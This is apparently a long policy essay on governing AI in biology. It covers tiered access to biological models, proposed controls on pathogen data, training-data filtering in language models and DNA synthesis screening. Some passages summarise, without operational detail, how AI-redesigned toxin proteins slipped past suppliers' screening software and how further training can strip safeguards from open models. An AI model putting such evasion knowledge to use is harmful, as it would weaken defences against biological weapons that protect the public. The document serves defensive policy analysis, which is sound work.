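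The developer normally decides which level a tool belongs to. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they know that many developers have no access to any. As a shortcut, they suggest that the developer use a list adapted from the Global Risk Index to consider how someone could misuse that type of tool. The tool may then move up a level if it learned from new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. For example, a tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at Level 1, and a large general model of protein sequences would be at Level 2 if nobody had tested its results in a laboratory. Level 4 is for tools such as a model trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments. Most academics want to publish openly, which gives them a reason to choose Level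 1, and nobody will check their choice unless a funder or platform gets involved.

Some companies already use tiers like these. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 through a website, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Microsoft worked with IBBIS to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-altered sequences can get past DNA suppliers' checks. So managed access is workable for large companies, which often also have commercial reasons to hold a model back. University laboratories have fewer staff and usually gain nothing by keeping a tool private.

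### Tiered release of general-purpose models

Carter and Butchello would restrict a biological tool in proportion to its danger, while Özcan and colleagues would open a general-purpose model to the extent that its developer has shown it to be safe. The difference matters most when the risks can't be properly assessed. In that case, a biological tool would probably stay open if its developer followed NTI's advice, whereas an advanced language model would stay closed.

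Özcan and colleagues set out fairly clear steps for tiered access. Before any release, the developer would assess the model against the best current standard for measuring risk. If the model stayed below the danger thresholds, the developer could publish the weights. If it exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it after an identity check, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet their users. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that gives them no access to the weights. The developer could open the model fully only with credible evidence that it can effectively reduce the risks. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never qualify, and that most of the world would then have no access to them.

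The evidence could take the form of a safety case, an approach that AISI has developed. The developer makes a precise claim about safety, supplies evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. I think a safety case for open weights would have to cover what the model can do after its safeguards are removed and it is trained further, because someone will do this. Showing that such a model is safe is much harder than showing that a chatbot is safe with its filters in place. The only convincing case may be that the model never had the dangerous ability, perhaps because the developer left certain data out of training.

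Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and the tests, with help from specialists in areas such as chemical weapons. No common standard existed when they wrote, and they show why one company's caution achieves little without one. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might add to the risk of biological and other unconventional weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, after an update that May, outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check before it published the weights.

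### Assessment and reporting before release

NTI's framework depends on developers choosing to follow it. Halstead doubted that self-regulation would last among the makers of biological tools, because a large and varied group across many countries would all have to follow the same norms. He thought government might eventually have to require approval before anyone publishes an especially high-risk tool. He would use regular literature reviews, like those CLTR proposed, to judge whether such a rule is necessary.

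In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some developers to report to the government, a lighter duty than getting approval. The order applied to anyone who trained a model mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. These developers had to tell the government about their plans and how they managed risk, including any tests for dangerous abilities and any protection against theft. They could still publish the model afterwards. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

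Halstead found at most three publicly known models above the reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, while RAND Europe and CLTR later counted more than a thousand tools in the field. A small tool trained on measurements from a dangerous pathogen might need only a tiny fraction of that computation, so its developer would not have had to report it. New laboratory data is the first factor that Carter and Butchello think should raise a tool's risk level, and size is not on their list.

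The threshold would also become less useful over time, as cheaper computing brought ordinary tools above it and better algorithms let capable ones stay below it. A duty to report any tool trained on certain kinds of pathogen data would be better targeted, but officials would first have to agree which data matter, and might then prefer to restrict the data themselves.

### The Paris workshop

NTI and RAND held an expert meeting on thresholds on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sella Nevo of RAND chaired it. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports about 25 participants from government, industry and research institutions. NTI mentions staff of AI safety institutes, model developers and biosecurity specialists. The participants filled in questionnaires beforehand, then had three sessions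 on thresholds and mitigations, research priorities, and how their organisations could work together.

Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), who wrote up the proceedings under the same title, report strong support for "if–then" thresholds, under which experts agree in advance on a measurable sign of danger and on what will happen if it appears. For example, if a biological tool passed a certain test, its developer could offer it only through a host. Such thresholds let people act without first working out the full size of the risk, which CLTR found difficult. The participants also discussed access controls, secure computing and audits, and wanted safe substitute tasks for testing general-purpose models and specialised tools.

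The organisers' public summaries list points of agreement but no disputes. The participants agreed on what a threshold should look like, but they seem to have left open the hardest question, which is where to set it. According to NTI, they stressed that technical experts needed to agree on which AI abilities pose an unacceptable biological risk, and that policymakers would then have to support the definition. Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, *From capability uplift to capability governance* proposed if–then triggers for biosecurity, but warned that its examples were not validated thresholds and might be hard to apply without resources.

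Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that everyone at the workshop came from an advanced industrial economy. Scientists elsewhere would also have to pass the checks, and would find it harder to do so.

### A hypothetical application

Suppose a virology group at a public university in a middle-income country wants to download a full protein design model and train it further on the group's own data, to help adapt a vaccine to a local strain. The developer, a laboratory in a rich country, has put the model at Level 4.

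The university's email system is unreliable and the staff use personal addresses, so the automated check fails. Someone at the developer's laboratory has to read the group's explanation and look up the university's website. The group leader then shows a passport and a short list of papers in regional journals on a video call. The group has no grant to show for the project check because the university funds the work from its ordinary budget. The group sends a letter from the dean instead, and the developer calls a colleague of the group leader who knows the plans. The group then signs a licence that forbids sharing, so its partner at another university has to apply separately. A large American university, with a grant number and institutional email addresses, could pass the same checks with far less effort.

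Hosted access would be easier for the group. It would still have to prove who it is and explain why it needs the tool, but it would not need project documents or powerful computers. Some hosts let users train a model further on their own data without seeing the weights, which might be all the group wants. But its requests would involve a pathogen, so the host would probably flag them, and the work would stop until someone reviewed them. The work would end if the developer ran out of money to host the model.

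The model's rating affects the group's access more than the vetting does. At Level 3, the group could use the hosted model after showing its affiliation, and at Level 2 anyone could use it without checks. If Özcan and colleagues' approach applied to protein models, the group could download the model if its members counted as credentialed researchers, and would otherwise have to work in a sandbox. Either way, the group will need to order DNA to test its designs. The supplier may then vet the group again and ask for more documents than the developer did, such as a signed approval from the university's biosafety officer.

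### Objections and replies

Many of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about fairness to groups like this one. The usual signs of legitimacy favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Sandbrink similarly worried about limiting powerful capabilities to a few actors. Carter and Butchello's main reply is that open weights are less accessible than they seem, because people need computers and programming skill to run them. A hosted tool with a simple interface could reach more scientists in poorer countries than a download would. Some of those they consulted also wanted access to be free or cheap, and wanted a person rather than software to judge each application.

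I think this is a good reply for scientists who only want to use a tool, but a weaker one for those who want to build on it or do not want their research to depend on a foreign host. Flexible rules that accept a reasonable explanation in place of paperwork also help dishonest applicants as well as honest ones. In the Munich scenario, the extremists got their materials by posing as a biotechnology startup. Such a group could probably get access to a hosted tool in the same way, though the host would then have a record of its requests.

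Academic developers would also have to pay for all this. The smaller organisations in the case studies mentioned hosting fees, legal fees for licences, and staff time to check users. A laboratory where people leave every few years would struggle to keep even a simple registration system going. The US national laboratories in the case studies avoided these problems because they already had the computers, lawyers and security staff. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide cheap hosting, pay for shared platforms and commission standard licences. They also expect few tools to reach Levels 3 and 4, so most developers would need no more than a registration page. If funders do not pay, I expect most laboratories to keep publishing everything, since this costs almost nothing and helps researchers' careers.

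Open publication also lets other scientists check a model, and some developers believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses. Most journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools openly. One group in the case studies built a restricted model of how epidemics spread and found very few journals that would publish its results. Carter and Butchello reply that developers can give reviewers full access, and should treat checking or reproducing a result as a legitimate reason to have the model. *Science* did publish Microsoft's study, even though some of its data and tools were available only in tiers. But managed access would still lose some accidental discoveries, because nobody applies to examine a problem they do not yet suspect. I think that loss is worth accepting for a few Level 4 tools, but not for hundreds of ordinary ones.

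It is still unclear who would run the vetting. Developers could do it, but few have the time or the training. A US national laboratory has the resources, but some foreign scientists might not trust it. One interviewee also said some researchers may be reluctant to identify themselves in case their interests make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello think organisations that already know their users could do it best. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological tools, and can recognise many applicants as its grantees or partners. This suits the most dangerous tools, but scientists outside the network most need a fair hearing. Someone could also set up an independent platform, or journals could host the tools they publish. If several vetters covered similar tools,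 an applicant refused by one could try a more lenient one, unless the vetters shared their refusals.

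## The view that dangerous data should be restricted instead of models

Vetting the users of a biological tool achieves little if anyone can get the data behind it and train an equivalent. Some researchers would therefore control the data and leave most models unrestricted. Many people can copy code and rent computing power, but measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory, specialist staff and a lot of money. Few areas of biology beyond protein sequences and structures have well-curated datasets, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of work by the US National Academies.

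Governments could decide who gets the most hazardous data. Developers can also leave it out when they train models, and a few already do.

### The proposal in *Science*

In February 2026, *Science* published "Biological data governance in an age of AI" by Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, Jassi Pannu, a physician at Johns Hopkins, and colleagues, some of them at Oxford. They asked governments to limit access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". Most biological data would stay open, including anything already in public databases.

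The proposal is mainly about biological tools. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu said the concern was models that learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text, not ordinary chatbots. In her testimony to a US congressional committee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), she gave an example of the data she would protect: comprehensive records of how genetic changes alter the behaviour of pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

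The precedent for restricting data is medical privacy. Scientists already accept that they must apply to use health records or people's genetic data, and governments in the United States and Europe run systems that let them do research without exposing patients. The comparison shows that scientists can work under access rules, but it is a weaker guide to how those rules should work. Medical researchers look for general patterns, such as which patients respond to a drug, and can publish them safely if the individual records stay hidden. With pathogen data, the general pattern may itself be the hazard, and a model trained on the data carries that pattern out of the restricted system in its weights.

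News reports overstated the support for the plan. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, and Newsmax reported that they had published the paper. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a longer companion to the *Science* article, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a 2025 conference. The conference marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed early safety rules for genetic engineering. The companion paper offers its detailed scheme as a way to help design such controls, so the endorsement does not cover its tiers. Open Philanthropy, which funds CLTR, also supported several of the people who wrote the companion paper.

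### Five levels of data

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so Level 3 data need not come from a Level 3 laboratory.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
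| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species, survive or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the particular use |
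| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At Levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. Approved users send their code to the system, and only results that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can handle the training of a large AI model, which needs far more computing power than most health research.

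The plan therefore restricts a few models as well as data. Bloomfield and colleagues would stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, so a university could not publish such a model openly. Other developers would find it easier to publish, because releasing a model's weights is less worrying when the data needed to make it dangerous is hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as a benefit for open-source developers.

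Some of the proposed technology isn't ready. Level 3 calls for confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data even from the people who run the system. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that reliably masking sensitive data throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Watermarks that would let officials trace a leak do not reliably survive editing. Simpler measures, such as identity checks, access logs and download limits, already exist and would provide much of the protection at the lower levels.

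### Who would set the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specifying which virus families, measurements and quantities of data fall into each level. Before collecting any data, a lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A local or regional committee would then review the decision by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

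Each of these features responds to a criticism of existing oversight. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, screen requests for human genetic data. They can take months, and applicants have little chance of overturning a refusal. The NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, so its impartiality is doubtful. Its rules mostly bind only the scientists it funds, whereas the Board's would also cover private companies. If Congress moves slowly, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the NIH, or its equivalents abroad, write a first version of the rules. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed using the conditions on NIH grants for enforcement, alongside a compulsory national scheme.

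British advisers could borrow the design, though the institutions are American. The UK government has its own guidance for organisations that hold genomic data.

The Board would revisit the rules regularly, because both AI and the collection of pathogen data are changing fast. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses. The most important, they say, is that a model needs measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, before it can learn the most dangerous things. Yet several existing models predict how well a virus will fare from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough that way, the scheme would restrict the wrong data and need revision. Testing this means training models with and without particular kinds of data and comparing them, which few people have done.

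### Biological tools that left data out

Some developers of open biological tools have already excluded viral data voluntarily. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA across all forms of life and can propose new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, excluding viruses that infect animals, plants, humans and other complex organisms. NVIDIA, which helped to develop Evo 2, lists the same exclusion for its predecessor, Evo. The British charity Progress Educational Trust, in *Evo 2 marks first year*, calls Evo 2 the largest fully open biological AI model and says the viruses were excluded to reduce misuse. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, also removed viral proteins from the training data of its openly released version.

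Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly on tests of its predictions about viruses that infect humans. This would hardly affect a geneticist studying inherited disease, but a scientist trying to predict which variants might escape a vaccine has lost a useful tool. For biosecurity the loss is good news, because it suggests that a model does not simply pick up the missing knowledge from other biological data.

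Models can keep valuable abilities when sensitive data is left out of their training. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that researchers used models including Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Bacteriophages might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. According to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, the researchers also checked that the models could not independently work out how to make the viruses dangerous to people. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* (2026) recommended that developers keep excluding sensitive viral sequences.

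Few developers have followed the example, and Epoch AI found that hardly any biological tools have a documented safeguard. One reason is that developers have no official list of data to exclude. Pannu told Axios that they make their "best guess" and drop viral data, which may remove harmless material and miss other kinds of hazardous material. Another reason is competition. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes excluding large amounts of data as the main option, and observes that the most competitive AI models are built on enormous volumes of general data. A developer that excludes data is therefore at a disadvantage to any rival that does not.

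### Filtering what language models read

The same method works differently in language models, because hazardous knowledge is scattered through ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering that text could protect open-weight language models. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

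The researchers trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of unfiltered text, and the others on the same amount of text after software had removed documents related to dual-use biology.

The filtering software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. In the main phase of training, the team dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared two approaches. One again dropped every flagged document, about 9% of the total. The other passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, and dropped only about 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so the extra computing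 is a poor reason not to filter.

The team then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They also tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training, since anyone who downloads a model can do the same. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 rounds on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred rounds.

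This is the best evidence so far for a safeguard that survives open release. CLTR wanted government to fund research into such safeguards. It also gives developers of open language models some evidence for a safety case.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far weaker than the leading open ones and were not trained as chatbots, and that the effect might differ at larger scale. They also note that multiple-choice questions about stand-in topics are a rough measure of whether a model would help with a weapon, and that the filters removed a great deal of harmless text, which could have effects that standard tests miss. The team tried adding false information about the hazardous topics to confuse the model further, but it did not help.

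Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. A filtered model could answer the questions when given the relevant scientific abstract, and AI agents that search the web find such material themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model relying on such material probably gives little uplift, because the user could have run the search too. That holds for facts that are easy to find and understand, but it is less reassuring if the hard part is making sense of the papers, which capable language models are good at.

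O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said in 2025 that they filter hazardous material from their training data, but that none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result. So an outsider cannot tell whether an open-weight language model from one of these companies has the kind of protection that the experiment measured.

### How long exclusion lasts

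*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* report tests showing that users can partly undo data exclusion in open biological tools. O'Brien and colleagues tested safeguards on open language models, and none withstood every attack.

Some of the people who proposed the data levels did part of this research on biological tools, and it is the strongest argument for their plan. Excluding data protects only as long as the missing data is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about language models. Further training is cheap, so they expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, and they note that the fairly harmless research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000. A dangerous equivalent might be harder to assemble, though nobody knows by how much.

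Voluntary exclusion by one developer and public control of data therefore depend on each other. Leaving data out of a model's training adds some delay even when everyone can download the data, but it adds a good deal more when only approved scientists can use it. Exclusion also suits closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous knowledge out of its language model and connect the model to a specialised database only for users it trusts.

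### Objections and replies

Much of the data is already public, and the proposal would leave it public. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* adds that some experts doubt whether excluding pathogen data would limit the worrying abilities much, since design methods often draw on unrelated or widely available data. Leaving viral data out of ESM3 and Evo 2 clearly made both models worse with viruses, which is evidence against the strong form of this doubt. It does not settle the question, because prediction tests do not directly measure the ability to design anything. Controls on new data would matter least at Level 1, which covers the kind of viral sequences that scientists have shared for decades, and most at Levels 3 and 4, where laboratories have yet to make much of the data that would worry Pannu and Bloomfield. A government that wanted to start small could begin with Levels 3 and 4.

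Definitions of hazard also go out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules that leave little to local judgement, and they criticise American policy on dual-use research for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would do. Their own levels use the same phrase, though they intend the Board to replace it with exact criteria. Exact criteria date fastest, because a new method of measurement or type of model can suddenly make them irrelevant. Regular revision helps only if the Board works quickly, and the committees that Bloomfield and colleagues cite as a warning were slow. Even so, an outdated rule about data does less damage than an outdated rule about models, because a scientist can still apply for the data.

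The most serious objection is that vaccine research needs much of the same data. The World Health Organization regards sharing pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally favourable commentary from the University of Virginia, describes how scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Some of that research would probably have fallen into Level 3 or 4.

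The *Science* article addresses this by letting expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel would have had to decide before the danger was clear, perhaps before it had met. The Virginia commentary proposes an exception that works quickly and without a committee. Governments could, for instance, lift the controls automatically when health authorities report a new human virus, and let the Board decide later whether to restore them. Everything published in the meantime would stay public permanently, including any data the controls were meant to restrict. That is acceptable once an outbreak is under way, since delaying a vaccine by a few weeks can cause many deaths.

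Outside outbreaks the conflict is milder, because vaccine researchers could still apply to use the data. The burden would fall unevenly, as it does with managed access to models. The *Science* article says that biosecurity rules should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay to build a shared secure platform so that small laboratories could comply, with fees supporting its running costs. Shared data is valuable to these laboratories. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits large public datasets with speeding up work on medicines and vaccines for future pandemics, and favours secure, tiered sharing over closing them off.

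## The view that controls should fall on DNA orders and outbreak detection

Restrictions on data would not affect biological tools that people have already downloaded. Some advisers therefore focus on what a model's user has to do next. A design cannot cause harm until someone makes it, which takes materials, a laboratory and skill. These advisers would check orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and watch for unusual outbreaks in case the checks fail.

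### The argument for controlling the physical steps

Piers Millett, who runs IBBIS, told a House of Lords inquiry in April 2024 that governments have a "much better ability to interdict or interfere" at the point where a digital design turns back into biology (Science and Technology Committee, *Engineering biology*, 2024, transcript).

The small number of DNA suppliers supports this view. Millett understood that only a few companies make synthetic DNA in the UK and that all of them were already taking part in discussions about how to check orders. By contrast, the Global Risk Index found more than a thousand biological tools, and anyone can copy the open ones.

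An inspector could also learn more from an order for DNA than from an order for anything else an attacker would have to buy. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, points out that DNA is the only item on the list of supplies that is specific to a type of virus. Laboratories around the world use the others, such as cells and enzymes, for routine medical and industrial work, so orders for them would show little.

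An order for DNA is also easier to judge than a question to a chatbot. Sophie Rose of CLTR, who gave evidence alongside Millett, said that someone planning harm might sound like a PhD researcher until quite late in the process. That makes it hard to train a language model to refuse the right questions. A DNA supplier knows exactly which sequence the customer wants, even if it cannot always tell what the sequence does.

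Checking DNA orders works whether the design came from an open biological tool, a closed chatbot or an old journal article. This matters because people can do great harm without AI. Millett told the peers that when Britain had its own biological weapons programme in the 1940s, none of its facilities came close to the containment standards of a modern high-security laboratory. Checks on orders also place no limits on open models, so scientists who use them lose only some time when they order DNA.

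The high price of building a virus's genome from scratch used to offer some protection, but no longer does. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building one in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it.

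### Instead of limits on models, or as well

Few advisers want these controls to replace all limits on models. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks comes closest, arguing that slowing development of the leading chatbots or strengthening their safeguards probably wouldn't prevent biological threats. The tools that matter most for design are specialised ones that cost a fraction as much to build, so governments would find them harder to slow down. The bioengineer also thinks these tools' medical uses are too valuable to ignore when deciding whether to slow them down.

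In 2024 Rose wanted physical controls to come first. She told the Science and Technology Committee, in line with CLTR's policy paper of that year, that it was too early to regulate AI models. In the meantime she wanted AISI to test the models regularly and compare the help they give with what people can find on the internet.

Several American bodies recommend controls on AI models as well as DNA screening. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that licensed auditors enforce safeguards in the leading AI models and that every DNA supplier screen orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes government tests of biological tools and a standard screening system. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission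 on Biodefense asks for model evaluations along with better screening and disease surveillance.

The bioengineer notes that heads of the largest AI companies have signed an open letter calling for a law on DNA screening. They may well be right, but their companies gain if the duty to prevent biological attacks falls on another industry. Their support is therefore weaker evidence for screening than the support of the DNA suppliers, who would have to pay for it.

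### How synthesis screening works

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Screening happens before manufacture.

The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other regulated agents, and flags any match above a set threshold. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares the protein the DNA would produce as well as the DNA itself, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

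The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is genuine, and whether their stated purpose makes sense. Rose added that the customer should work somewhere with the right level of laboratory safety for the order. A vaccine laboratory can have a good reason to buy a flagged sequence, so a flag normally leads to questions, and scientifically trained staff have to judge the answers.

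The proposals are least developed on what should happen after a supplier refuses an order, when a suspicious customer can simply try another company. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* proposes telling law enforcement in appropriate cases and creating a central system to detect orders split among several suppliers. The Belfer Center would require suppliers to report every customer who fails the legitimacy check. Scientists also need somewhere to take their concerns. Millett said that someone uneasy about a colleague's questions used to have only an anonymous police line, which had a high threshold for use. He thought the Biosecurity Leadership Council, on which he and Rose both sat, gave researchers a less formal way to reach government.

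IBBIS tries to remove the reasons suppliers give for not screening. Checking orders costs money, and companies do not like to show their customers' orders to a third party. In 2024 IBBIS was about to launch the Common Mechanism, a free tool that anyone can use to screen sequences. Millett also wanted a detailed international standard for checking orders and customers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had just published a general standard on making synthetic DNA and RNA, with only a short section on security. Millett argued that compliance officers in large companies find it very hard to ignore an ISO standard, so a detailed one would spread good practice without a new law.

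### Where screening has gaps

Screening was voluntary when Rose and Millett gave evidence. In the UK it still relies on guidance, and ministers have not yet decided whether to make it law. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to follow common principles, but no company has to join. Rose said suppliers had told CLTR that a legal duty would help. It would stop companies that skip the checks from undercutting those that pay for them, and it would give staff a simple answer when customers object to personal questions.

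A law would also need definitions that the industry lacks. Rose told the peers that suppliers disagree about which DNA sequences should raise an alarm, known as "sequences of concern", and about what makes a customer legitimate. Two companies could both screen conscientiously and still treat the same order differently.

Orders placed abroad are a larger problem for a country the size of the UK. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. A British customer can buy from any of them. Governments hesitate to burden their own companies if foreign rivals don't face the same cost, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents another free screening system as a way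 to avoid this problem.

Millett preferred to put the duty on buyers. Public funders could require scientists to use suppliers that screen, as the United States had chosen to do. He also suggested that companies selling biotechnology products in the UK might have to show that their researchers bought screened DNA, which would give foreign developers a reason to use suppliers that screen. Neither requirement would bind someone who has no grant and nothing to sell. Both would affect attackers only indirectly, by shrinking the market for suppliers that do not screen and so leaving attackers fewer places to buy.

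Benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks says this is more expensive and complicated than ordering, and suggests export controls on the machines if states fail to set up their own checks. Millett would also require the companies that make the machines to screen. Building the check into the machine would help more, and the free system described above can already run on benchtop equipment. But manufacturers would have to include it, and machines already in use would keep working without it.

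### The Microsoft study of AI-designed proteins

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it might miss a design that works like a known toxin but looks different. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann investigated whether AI had made such designs possible in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025.

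The team used openly available protein design tools, not chatbots, to produce altered versions of proteins that suppliers watch for. They generated more than 76,000 sequences based on 72 dangerous proteins, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*. Screening software from four suppliers did not reliably detect them. For one toxin, up to 100% of the altered versions passed, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

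The team kept this quiet for the ten months it took to develop a fix, which then went out to DNA companies worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. Some companies patched their software and others rebuilt it. Afterwards the software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. That figure is an average across all the proteins, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 100% miss rate, which was the worst result for a single toxin.

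The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. Computer predictions of whether a protein works are often wrong, and the true number of harmful designs that passed could be much lower than the study suggests. Still, 3% is worrying when design software is free. An attacker needs only one design that passes and works, though they would need laboratory tests to identify it.

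The gap is probably smaller for whole viruses than for single proteins. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks describes the Stanford experiment with AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. About 5% of the designs were viable, and all of those were at least 92% identical to a natural virus. Software that looks for resemblance should still recognise designs that close, provided the natural virus is in the database. This matters for priorities because a virus, unlike a toxin, can spread from person to person and cause a pandemic.

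The repair is a good argument for controls on DNA orders. The suppliers updated their software within months, whereas nobody can update the copies of a biological tool that people have downloaded. The repair was also improvised. Millett told the peers in April 2024 that biology still needed rules on who should be told of a security gap and when to make it public.

Better design tools will weaken this defence. The developers of the free system that runs on benchtop machines expect it to keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but they also expect protein design to undermine it gradually. Microsoft's team returned to the problem in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), written with co-authors from IBBIS, the industry consortium and two large DNA suppliers.

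One proposed answer is to judge a sequence by what it would do instead of what it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible for proteins, because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible sequences to work, and a model can learn which. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and leaving the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease until later. Nobody has yet built this into a system that suppliers could rely on.

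### What British advisers asked ministers to do

At the end of the Lords session, a member asked each witness for three recommendations to the next government. Millett's first was to keep moving towards requiring suppliers to screen orders and buyers to use suppliers that do. He also wanted the ISO standard, and export controls that cover databases of worrying sequences and parts of organisms as well as whole organisms.

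Rose put the government's ability to assess risk first, as CLTR did in its 2024 policy paper on biological tools. Her second recommendation was public guidance on good screening, with similar customer checks elsewhere in biotechnology, and her third was better oversight of dual-use research. She compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but an attacker has to get through all of them.

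Former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague (2025) proposed a law that would go further. Their paper for the Tony Blair Institute, *A New National Purpose*, recommended requiring every British laboratory and company that buys synthetic DNA to use a supplier that screens its orders. Like Millett's version, this would cover purchases from abroad, and it would also apply to private companies that receive no public grants. Blair and Hague warned that AI tools for protein design could make engineered viruses deadlier or more transmissible, but none of their key recommendations would restrict those tools.

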